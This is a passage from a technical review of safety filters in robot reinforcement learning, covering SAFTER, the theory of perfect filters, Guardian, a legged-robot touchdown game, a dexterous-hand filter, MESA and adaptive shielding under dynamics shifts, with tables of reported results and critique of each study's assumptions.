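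SAFTER treats the combined margin as a control barrier function, which gives a single condition of the form pᵀu + q ≥ 0. Here u is an input that the robot's speed command follows with a short lag. The closest acceptable input is

$$u^{*}=u_{\text{task}}+p\,\frac{\max\{0,\,-(p^{\top}u_{\text{task}}+q)\}}{p^{\top}p}$$

This is Dalal and colleagues' formula with the inequality reversed. They had to assume that only one constraint is active at a time, but SAFTER merges the constraints first, which makes the assumption true. The whole calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 when a solver handles the constraints separately.

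### Results on new maps

Cinun and Hu trained policies with SAC on five simulated maps. SAFTER first reached 90% success after about 4.1 million steps, 30.6% fewer than SAC without a filter. A version that kept the combined condition but used a numerical solver learned almost as fast, so the faster learning came from looking ahead rather than from the closed-form solution.

They then tested the finished policies on three new maps. The "low-shift" map has more obstacles and swaps the start and goal areas. The "medium-shift" map has narrower passages, and the "high-shift" map adds obstacles of different shapes and sizes with even tighter gaps. Each method ran for 500 episodes on each simulated map, and the methods also tested on the two real maps had 30 trials on each.

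| Success rate | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Filter for current clearance only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| SAFTER's condition with a numerical solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

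On the first real map, SAFTER succeeded 22 times in 30, and the best competing method, CBF-RL, succeeded 19 times (63.3%). That difference is too small to mean much. On the second map, SAFTER succeeded 23 times and the next best method 5 times.

SAFTER still failed in 38.6% of high-shift episodes, and every failure was a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. According to the filter's theorem, a robot that found no way past the obstacles should have stopped and run out of time, but no episode ended that way. The theorem assumes continuous filtering, but at top speed the robot can travel 20 cm between checks. The theorem also assumes that the legs carry out the commanded motion and that the scanner has detected every relevant obstacle. Cinun and Hu do not report which of these assumptions failed.

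These tests changed the maps but not the simulated robot, its leg controller or its stopping behaviour, and the scanner gave the filter the new obstacle positions at every step. The results therefore show how well a policy and its filter handle unfamiliar layouts, but they don't show that the filter would still work after a dynamics shift such as a heavy load or a slippery floor. If the robot's speed decayed half as quickly, it would need another 25 cm to stop from 2 m/s. The extra 60 cm of clearance might be enough to cover that, but Cinun and Hu did not test it. The dynamics in the real trials did differ from those in the simulation, but nobody measured by how much.

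### Switching the filter off

Cinun and Hu also ran the trained policies on the training maps with their filters disabled. Besides SAFTER and the filter for current clearance, they tested CBF-RL, which also rewards the policy for behaving safely on its own, and SEA-Nav, another navigation method for legged robots.

| Method | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Failures, filter off | Failures, filter on |
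|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav | 89.7% | 91.2% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Filter for current clearance only | 76.6% | 90.1% | 20.7% | 8.0% |
| SAFTER | 95.1% | 99.7% | 4.9% | 0.3% |

This test shows how much caution the policy itself has learned. SAFTER's policy had learned to avoid most obstacles on its own, yet removing the filter still made failures about 16 times as common. The policy trained with the current-clearance filter depended more on its filter.

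The filter may not be the only cause of SAFTER's cautious policy. The reward included a large penalty for collisions, and SAC without a filter also reached 90% success in training. The policy was not tested without the filter, either on the new maps, where that caution would matter more, or after fine-tuning for a different reward.

### Learning through the filter

Recovery RL had to store the proposed action so that the task policy could learn what the filter blocks. SAFTER stores the executed action instead, and its policy learns what the filter blocks through the filter's derivative. Its critic, which estimates reward rather than risk, scores executed actions. To improve the policy, the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed action, and how that would change the score.

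When the filter is correcting an action, the first of these is the matrix

$$\frac{\partial a^{*}}{\partial a_{\text{task}}}=I-\frac{gg^{\top}}{g^{\top}g}$$

which removes any change along g. In the ball example, suppose the critic's score would rise fastest if the velocity changed in the direction (1, 1). That is mostly towards the wall, where the filter would cancel the change. Multiplying by the matrix gives (0.16, −0.12), which runs along the wall, so the update changes only the part of the proposal that affects the ball's motion.

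Cinun and Hu compared this exact derivative with a common shortcut that replaces the matrix with the identity, as if the filter passed every change through unaltered. With the shortcut, the update in the ball example would keep pushing the proposal towards the wall. They also trained both versions without the small penalty that SAFTER normally subtracts from the reward each time the filter corrects an action.

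| Derivative in training | Penalty for corrections | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Identity | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Identity | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The shortcut lowered success on every map, including from 61.4% to 6.2% on the high-shift map. With the exact derivative, dropping the penalty helped on the two harder maps. One possible reason is that the penalty depends on the proposed action but the critic receives only the executed one, a mismatch that Cinun and Hu acknowledge. The critic therefore can't distinguish a proposal that needed a large correction from one that needed none.

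The exact derivative also has a drawback, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The filter corrects many unsafe proposals to the same action, so the policy can't learn which of them was closer to being safe. The car in front of the wall is an extreme case because its action has only one component. The filter allows an acceleration of 2.4 m/s² whether the car proposes 3 or 4, so the derivative is zero. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this can leave training stuck indefinitely.

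Markgraf and colleagues compared learning through the derivative with treating the filter as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does. Aliasing did more harm to learning through the derivative, but that approach could match or beat the other when extra terms penalised the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. SAFTER's experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the identity shortcut belongs to neither. The shortcut uses a critic that scores executed actions to adjust the proposed ones. A critic that scored proposals would learn that pushing harder towards the wall changes nothing.

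All four versions in the table used the same filter when they ran, yet their failure rates on the high-shift map ranged from 20.6% to 98.0%. Some of those failures may be falls, which the filter does not check for. But a filter with a correct model should prevent collisions under any task policy, so differences this large suggest that safety on this map depended heavily on what the policy had learned.

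## The proof that a perfect fixed filter costs no performance, and how policies behave under real filters

SAFTER's failure rate depended heavily on the task policy, even when the filter stayed the same. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter would make safety independent of the task policy and would not lower the best performance a safe policy can eventually reach. Engineers could then fine-tune a policy for any reward while keeping the filter frozen, but recent experiments show how far learned filters fall short of this.

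### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues require the probability of ever entering a forbidden state to be exactly zero, which is stricter than capping the chance of a violation or the expected cost. An action is therefore safe in state s only if every next state it could lead to, however unlikely, lies in the safe set. A_safe(s) denotes the set of safe actions in s.

A perfect filter is a function φ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. In every state of the safe set, it meets two conditions:

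$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ whenever } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

With a perfect filter, the executed action is always safe, and a safe proposed action always passes unchanged. This definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so it covers both switching to a fallback policy and action projection.

The filtered decision process is the original one with φ built into its dynamics and reward:

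$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)$$

The task policy proposes a, and the environment responds as if the policy had chosen φ(s, a). No proposal is dangerous in this process. For example, when the car is too close to the wall, a proposal to accelerate slows it down. Recovery RL stores the proposed action, so it in effect learns in such a process.

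### The three claims and why they hold

The safety claim is that the robot never leaves the safe set, whatever sequence of task policies the learning algorithm produces. This holds because each episode starts in the safe set and every executed action keeps the robot there.

With a fixed filter, the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, with dynamics and bounded rewards that don't change over time. Any algorithm proven to converge on ordinary decision processes therefore also converges on the filtered one, as long as it still meets the proof's other conditions, such as trying actions often enough. Such proofs exist for methods like Q-learning with a table of values, but generally not for methods that use large neural networks, with or without a filter.

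The optimality claim is that the best policy in the filtered process, when it runs through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never risks a violation. To prove this, let V(s) be the highest return available from state s. In the filtered process it satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,\phi(s,a))}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

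In the original process, the best safe policy satisfies a similar equation, without φ and with the maximum only over safe actions. Suppose the car can accelerate, coast or brake. Accelerating is unsafe, coasting is worth 6 and braking is worth 4, so the best safe choice is worth 6. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, the three proposals are worth 4, 6 and 4, and the best is still worth 6. The actions that can come out of a perfect filter are exactly the safe ones, because it blocks every unsafe action and passes every safe one. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions, so the two equations are identical.

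An equation of this kind has only one solution. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state, substituting each into the right-hand side gives values that differ by at most γd, because only the discounted future part changes. Substitution leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which is impossible when γ is below 1. The highest return is therefore the same in both processes. At deployment, the policy and filter produce the same actions and rewards as in training, so a policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return.

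The claim is that a policy trained with the filter performs as well as any other policy that never violates the constraint. A runner with a speed cap still gets less reward than one without a cap. The claim also applies only to performance at the end of training, not to how long training takes.

### Fine-tuning behind a perfect filter

The definition of a safe action does not depend on the reward. Fine-tuning the policy for a new reward therefore changes only r in the filtered process, and all three claims still apply, including safety for every policy that the fine-tuning produces. Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers need to build the filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same.

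The task policy also needs no safety term in its reward and no model of the filter. It only has to train with the filter in place, so that it learns from what happens to the actions it proposes.

### What is lost when an assumption fails

A change in the dynamics can undermine any of the three claims. Weaker brakes make the car's filter let through unsafe actions, as on the wet road. If the brakes improve, the filter blocks safe actions, and the policy can no longer reach the best safe return. If the dynamics keep drifting during training, the filtered process is no longer a fixed decision process, so the convergence proofs don't apply. Recovery RL has the same problem because its filter keeps learning.

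A change in the forbidden states has similar effects. The filter doesn't protect against a new obstacle that its designers left out, and it keeps enforcing a limit that no longer applies.

If the robot starts outside the safe set, no policy can guarantee its safety. Oh and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If some policy could guarantee safety from such a state, that state and every state the policy could reach from it would form a safe region. Adding this region would enlarge the safe set, which contradicts the assumption that the set is already the largest possible. A fallback policy may still make failure less likely, but the definition of a perfect filter requires nothing outside the safe set. The robot can end up outside the safe set after one hard push or one mistaken approval by the filter.

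Requiring zero risk can also leave the safe set empty. Suppose a drone flies in gusts that become less likely as they get stronger but have no maximum strength. Every state then carries some chance of a crash, so no state qualifies as safe. To apply the theorem, engineers have to choose a maximum disturbance, as they do for a robust filter.

If a filter passes some unsafe actions, the safety guarantee fails. If it blocks some safe ones, the robot remains safe, but training can do no better than the best policy the filter allows. Suppose a robot loses one point per step and the shortest route takes 20 steps through a narrow gap. If the filter wrongly blocks the gap and the detour takes 35 steps, training can't recover the 15-point difference.

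Finally, the filter must be the same in training and deployment, because the policy can come to depend on it, as in Recovery RL. If the filter replaced accelerating with coasting in the example above, proposing either action would be worth 6. A policy that proposes accelerating would then be optimal with the filter but would crash without it.

Adding a filter only at deployment causes a different problem. A perfect filter would keep the robot safe, but the policy has never learned how the filter changes its actions. It may repeatedly propose the same unsafe action, and the filter overrides it each time. The robot then makes little progress or moves jerkily.

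### Value-based and rollout-based filters on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a small car in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In the Goal task, the car drove to a target inside a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned more reward by driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation. The task policy learned from scratch with SAC, and they ran each method with five random seeds.

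Exact methods for computing the safe set stop working beyond about six dimensions, and the car's observations have 72 in one task and 40 in the other. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety margin under the safest available behaviour, and built two filters from them.

In value-based monitoring, the filter compares the network's estimate of the safety margin with a threshold and hands control to the fallback if the estimate is too low. This is fast, but the filter can let a dangerous action through if the network overestimates the margin.

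In rollout-based monitoring, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the proposal only if the car almost stops without a violation, since a stationary car is safe. An error in the learned fallback can't make this filter approve a dangerous action. If the fallback fails to stop the car in the simulation, the filter rejects the proposal, and the car continues the manoeuvre that passed the previous check. This method requires extra computation and an accurate simulator.

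With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task with any seed. With the value-based filter, it had some, but fewer than with SAC alone or with CPO. SAC's only safety measure was to end the episode at a violation, which cut off any further reward. CPO had the most violations in the Goal task, and SAC had the most in the Circle task.

In the Goal task, the policies behind both filters and the one trained with SAC alone reached similar returns. CPO had a much lower return after the shared budget of 100,000 steps but caught up with longer training. In the Circle task, the policy behind the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with a higher return than any other, including CPO after longer training. A filter can't raise the best return available to a safe policy, so the other methods had probably not found the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the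 filter speeds up learning by removing unproductive attempts that end at the wall.

The tests favour the filters. Training the fallback took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task policy, and the violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based filter's threshold by testing several values on the task and keeping the one with the best returns and fewest violations. Testing thresholds this way would be dangerous on a physical robot. The benchmark provides no equations of motion, so the rollouts presumably used the same simulator that ran the car, in which case the filter's predictions had no modelling error. The zero violations support the claim about safety during learning, but the reward stayed the same throughout each run, and the experiment did not fine-tune a finished policy for a new task.

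### A convergence proof for a filter with given rules

In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of proof for agents that learn first from recorded games and then by playing. A rule marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden, and the filter executes the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposes. They prove that learning converges when the value estimates consider only allowed actions at the next step. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one allowed action in every state.

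Cai and colleagues prove a weaker result than Oh and colleagues, who derive the safe actions from the dynamics and the forbidden states. Cai and colleagues take the rule that determines which actions are allowed as given, and their proof also holds for a rule that allows dangerous actions. It shows that learning converges to the best policy under the rule, but not that the rule prevents failures.

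The practical algorithm also evaluates a slightly different policy from the one it runs. Suppose the task policy gives a forbidden action 40% probability, action B 40% and action C 20%, and C is closest to the forbidden action. The filter replaces the forbidden action with C, so it executes B 40% of the time and C 60%. When estimating values, the algorithm instead drops the forbidden action and rescales the other probabilities, which gives B 67% and C 33%.

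On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps in each, the method had a mean score of 3.02 times the human score and a median of 1.25 times. The next best method, EfficientZero V2, had a mean of 2.69 and a median of 1.23. The published version, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), reports the same mean. Removing the filter lowered the score in all six games where Cai and colleagues tested this. In Amidar, for example, the score fell from 286 to 172. In Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative filter.

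These results are more informative about performance than about safety. In many Atari games, a player who loses a life also loses points, so a filter that prevents this can raise the score. A constraint that conflicts with the reward would be a harder test. The method's scores also vary between experiments, with 7,245 at Seaquest in the main comparison but 3,062 in the comparison of filters.

### A touchdown game in which the policy trains behind its filter

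Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to compete against each other behind a filter. Two Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If they collide, the one approaching faster is at fault.

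Wu and colleagues built the filter first, training a fallback policy and a safety critic against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot violate its constraints. This training did not involve the goal of the game. During play, the critic rates whether an action is safe against the opponent's worst move. The filter searches for the safe action closest to the one the task policy proposes, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. Wu and colleagues then trained the task policies with this filter active, without penalizing interventions, and kept it active during the matches.

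Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues to games, where the best policy depends on the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium behind perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players must act safely. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same switch behind its filter, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the pair would not have been an equilibrium behind the filters. The proof does not cover an opponent that may act unsafely.

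Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others in simulation. One ends the episode at a violation, one subtracts a fixed penalty, and one is CPO. The fourth, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty during training to keep violations within a budget. They also tested the policies from these four methods with the filter added only for the matches. The table covers the touchdown game and a variant in which one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out. A game counts as safe for a robot if it committed no violation.

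| Training method | Filter in matches | Touchdown: wins | Touchdown: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
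| Fixed penalty | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| CPO | No | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter for the matches made the robots safer in seven of the eight comparisons, but it hardly improved their win rates in the touchdown game. In the attack and defence game, three of the four methods won less often with the filter, and the early-termination method's win rate fell from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play. They report no intervention counts, so the evidence for this is indirect. But all the methods used the same learning algorithm and network, so the policy trained with the filter probably won more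 because it had learned to work with it.

This policy was also harder to exploit. Its most successful opponent had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the result also held against robots that the proof doesn't cover.

A perfect filter would have made every game safe for every filtered policy. With the same learned filter, the share of safe games in the attack and defence game ranged from 69% to 88%, depending on the policy. Fine-tuning could therefore make the robot less safe even if the filter stayed the same. The policy trained behind the filter was also penalised for violations, since a violation lost the game. Fine-tuning for a reward that didn't depend on violations would remove that penalty.

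Wu and colleagues then tested a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, the policy trained behind the filter scored seven touchdowns and stayed safe in eight trials. As defender, it held out until time expired in seven trials and stayed safe in nine. Early termination, the next best method, scored five touchdowns and held out six times. These differences are small for ten trials per role. The competing policies ran without a filter, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of training behind it. The CPO robot had no violations as defender but never stopped the human, because it mostly crossed the field.

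### A robot hand with a filter added afterwards

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) first trained a task policy to control a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand moves an object to a requested position and orientation without dropping it. They trained a separate policy for each of four objects: a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass. Training took 28 to 30 hours per object, except for the wineglass, which took 42. They then froze the policy and trained a filter on top of it in about 4 hours. Making the policy itself more careful would have meant repeating the long training for each new drop penalty.

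The filter has no monitor that decides when to intervene. It adds a correction δ to every action, and until the object falls it earns a reward at each step of

$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

The weight w sets the penalty for corrections. With w = 0.5, changing every joint's command by 20% of its limit lowers the reward for that step from 1 to 0.98, while dropping the object ends all further reward. The filter therefore learns to make small corrections that keep the object in the hand. Chuang and colleagues varied w during training and gave it to the filter as an input, so an operator can adjust the filter's caution after training.

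This filter fails both conditions for a perfect filter, because it alters safe actions and doesn't prevent every drop. It also receives no information about the goal, so it can't detect whether a correction interferes with the task.

Chuang and colleagues tested the system on the real hand with 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. When motion capture supplied the object's position, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the policy relied on a depth camera at the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46 and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%. Most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, whose position the system often misjudged from the camera images. For the other three objects, drops fell from 37 to 6.

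They also compared the filter with value-based filters in simulation, using the rubber duck.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Value-based, closest approved action | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Value-based, switching to a fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The row for the closest approved action shows the setting whose drop rate was most similar to the learned correction's. Chuang and colleagues observed that objects often slipped suddenly from grasps that looked stable. They suggest that small, constant corrections may work better here than a filter that has to predict a drop before it intervenes.

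The filter was less reliable in unfamiliar situations. It still helped when the arm swung the hand around, raising the number of trials without a drop from 32 to 38 out of 40. But with goals farther from the palm, it lowered success for three of the four objects without reducing the number of drops. In a longer task that involved picking up the duck and setting it upright, successes fell from 7 to 3 out of 10 trials. Chuang and colleagues could not identify the reason but noted that picking up objects was far outside what the policy and the filter had been trained to do.

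### Whether the hand's filter would survive fine-tuning

Chuang and colleagues did not fine-tune the policy after training the filter, but two features of their design should help the filter cope with a changed policy. The filter receives the proposed action as an input, so it can respond when the proposals change. They also added random noise to the proposals during training, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Small changes from fine-tuning would probably stay within that range.

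However, fine-tuning changes a policy consistently, whereas random noise tends to average out over successive steps. A policy fine-tuned for speed might use new grasps that the filter never encountered. The filter also learned which corrections are enough when the old policy proposes the next action. A small correction is enough if the old policy tightens its grip after a slip, but the same correction may no longer prevent a drop if fine-tuning removes that habit. Recovery RL's critic has a similar weakness because its risk estimates also depend on the current policy. Chuang and colleagues list the need to train a filter for each policy as a limitation, and name a filter that works with any policy as a goal for future research.

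The filter in the touchdown game is a better candidate for freezing. It learned from an adversary and its own fallback, without any task policy, and it usually improved safety for policies that had trained without it. But safety rates still varied widely, so the choice of policy matters even with this filter.

Engineers could retrain the hand's filter after each round of fine-tuning. This would be practical for occasional updates if they have a simulator in which the hand can drop objects thousands of times, but much harder for a policy that adapts continuously. A round of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning during the hand policy's own training took 2.5 to 2.8 hours, and the version of the filter that uses motion capture takes about 2.5 hours to train. By the time a new filter was ready, the policy could already have changed again.

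## MESA: updating the safety critic after a robot's joints fail

The hand's filter took hours of simulated practice to train. A robot whose leg motor has just lost power needs an updated filter sooner than that, and without thousands of falls. The forbidden states are the same as before, so a runner still must not hit its head on the ground. But a stride that used to be safe may now end that way, so a frozen critic is out of date. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) proposed an early way to adapt the critic and the recovery policy to the new dynamics, using recordings from other versions of the robot and a smaller set from the damaged one.

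### Finding weights that adapt quickly

MESA has three phases. Before the failure, it trains a safety critic on recordings from several systems with different dynamics, such as accident logs from earlier robots. After the failure, it uses recordings from the damaged robot to adjust the critic and train a recovery policy. The robot then learns its task as in Recovery RL, where the critic and recovery policy keep learning, but never from the task reward.

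One simple way to use the old recordings is multi-task training, which pools them and looks for the critic weights ψ with the lowest average error. Meta-learning instead looks for a starting point from which a little further training gives a low error on any of the systems. MESA uses MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which minimises the error that remains after one gradient step:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_i L_i\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

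L_i is the critic's error on the recordings from system i, and α is the step size.

Suppose the critic has a single weight ψ, which should be 0 for system A and 10 for system B. The errors are L_A = ½ψ² and L_B = 4.5(ψ − 10)². The pooled error is lowest at ψ = 9, close to B's value, because B's error rises faster. From there, with α = 0.1, one step on B's data moves the weight to 9.9, but one step on A's data moves it only to 8.1. MAML starts at ψ = 1. It can start this far from B's value because B's data produce large steps. One step moves the weight to 9.1 on B's data and to 0.9 on A's, within 0.9 of the right value in both cases.

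Luo and colleagues optimised the critic to adapt in one step, but they updated it for 500 steps on the new system's data (100 in the navigation tasks). A critic trained only on the new data took 10,000 steps (2,000 in navigation).

The adapted critic is too strict at first. Luo and colleagues consider this useful, because it prevents early violations and the critic relaxes as it learns from the task policy's behaviour. They say the critic is strict because the recordings consist largely of violations, but by their own counts only 3.5% to 28% of the training transitions were violations. A likelier reason is that random or half-trained policies produced the recordings, so the critic estimates how risky an action is when clumsy actions follow it.

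### Longer poles and disabled joints

Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In two navigation tasks, an agent had to steer around walls, and its position responded to commands differently in each system. In another task, a cart balanced a pole that was 0.4 to 0.8 units long in training and 1 unit long in the test.

In the other two tasks, a two-legged running robot had to keep its head off the ground, and a four-legged one had to keep its torso off the ground. Each training set came from a robot with one unpowered joint, and the test used a fault that none of those sets included. In all five tasks, the robot's observations did not directly show what had changed.

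| Task | Training sets | Transitions in each | Transitions from the new system | Of which violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cart and pole | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner | 4 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Four-legged runner | 3 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

MESA cut violations during task learning by up to half while performing the task about as well as the best alternative. The gains were clearest with the two runners. With the pole, MESA did about as well as the other methods. CARL, an earlier method that plans with a learned model of the dynamics, also kept the runners mostly safe, but they made little progress at running.

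In the navigation tasks, multi-task training led to only slightly more violations than MESA. Luo and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour in these tasks depends little on the dynamics. The agent should turn away from a wall whether a command moves it a little more or a little less. A disabled joint, however, changes which movements make a runner fall, so a critic trained on pooled data has to fit conflicting examples. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

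Luo and colleagues also tested the two-legged runner with partial failures, in which the affected joints kept 50% to 95% of their power. The training sets contained only complete failures. MESA again had fewer violations than multi-task training, and the robot ran better.

### The failures needed for an update

The reported reductions cover only the last phase, when the robot learns its task. Before that, Luo and colleagues collected 40,000 transitions from each damaged runner by driving it with random commands for 40 episodes, which continued after a violation. The four-legged runner had 11,200 violations, equal to more than a quarter of its transitions. The count is probably of time steps, so a robot lying on the ground would add one at every step and the number of separate falls would be lower. Even so, the procedure could badly damage a real robot.

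The two-legged runner did almost as well with a quarter of the data, or ten episodes, but its performance got worse with an eighth. If the violations were evenly spread, the ten episodes still contained about 600 of them. MESA reduced later violations, but it learned the new limits from failures in the new system. It also can't detect that a joint has failed, so someone has to decide when to collect new data.

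MESA needs these failures because its critic, like SQRL's, learns from labels that mark only violations. But a heavy load or a slippery floor affects every step the robot takes, so a filter can detect it from ordinary safe motion. Several filters from 2025 and 2026 adapt this way, without failures in the new system.

### Inferring the dynamics from ordinary motion

These filters keep their network weights fixed and take recent experience as input. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods like MESA that update weights for each new system. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a filter to agents that adapt without updating their weights.

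Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, tested such a filter on a real four-legged robot running between obstacles. One network estimates the payload, the centre of mass and the friction from the robot's last 50 observations. A second network uses this estimate to predict whether the robot will reach its goal without a collision, and a recovery policy takes over if it predicts failure. They trained both networks in simulation, where the true values were available.

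The real robot completed 26 of 32 trials without a collision, compared with 11 for an earlier version that did not estimate the dynamics. With a 5 kg payload, it succeeded in 7 of 8 trials, compared with 1 for the earlier version. On a slippery floor, it succeeded in 6 of 8, compared with none. The task policy also receives the estimate, so the filter may not account for the whole improvement. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the estimate with random numbers in simulation, collisions rose from 1% of trials to 100%. The system therefore needs a reasonable estimate to avoid collisions, but it has no guarantee of getting one.

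Fine-tuning the task policy could make this filter out of date even if the dynamics stay the same. The estimator first learned from motion under the task policy alone, and it was less accurate when the recovery policy also controlled the robot. Further training on motion from both policies reduced collisions in simulation from 3.1% to 1.1%. A fine-tuned task policy would also move the robot differently, so the estimator might again receive unfamiliar data. Like Recovery RL's critic, the estimator predicts collisions on the assumption that the old task policy remains in use.

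Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, give the safety critic a learned summary of the agent's experience in the current task. With all weights fixed, a simulated runner had almost no violations on new tasks. But the tasks differed in the direction or speed that earned reward, not in the dynamics, so the result doesn't show that the critic would work after a joint breaks. The network that produces the summary learns from both the reward and the safety signal, so further training on a new reward would break the gradient condition for a separate filter.

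Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer a model of the dynamics instead. They predict the next state as a weighted sum of fixed networks:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks g_i learned from a million simulated steps. A least-squares fit to observed transitions sets the weights b_i, so the prediction can adapt to a change in mass or friction without retraining the networks. When the robot is close to an obstacle, the filter samples several actions from the task policy and predicts how much room each would leave. It subtracts a margin for error from each prediction and executes one of the safest actions that still leave some room.

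Kwon and colleagues set the margin by conformal prediction, which uses the size of past errors to choose a limit that new errors should rarely exceed. If at most a share δ of errors exceeds the limit, they show that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

The term ε̄ accounts for steps where the filter finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%, so even with ε̄ = 0 the bound allows 20 violating steps in a 1,000-step episode. Because the bound applies to a long-run average, it also allows a cluster of violations just after a sudden change, before the margin has grown. As in SQRL, every candidate action comes from the task policy, so ε̄ will rise if fine-tuning makes most candidates unsafe.

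In simulation, Kwon and colleagues varied gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia between episodes, including values outside the training range. The filter worked best when the task policy was also trained with an extra safety term, a combination that kept violations low without losing much reward. They did not test it on a real robot. The filter usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it would intervene too late in a system like the braking car.

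An engineer may also have no model or recordings to start from. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) learn the dynamics and the filter together. The filter keeps the robot away from failures and from regions where the model is uncertain. As the robot safely collects data, those regions shrink and the filter lets the robot do more. On a cart with a pole and a simulated walker, the method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe-learning methods.

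### Guarantees for unknown dynamics

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a much stronger guarantee, but an expert has to write down the form of the dynamics. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The expert proves that the filter is safe for all values of θ and φ within given bounds. The filter assumes the weakest braking the bounds allow, and noisy measurements of acceleration tighten the bounds as the train runs.

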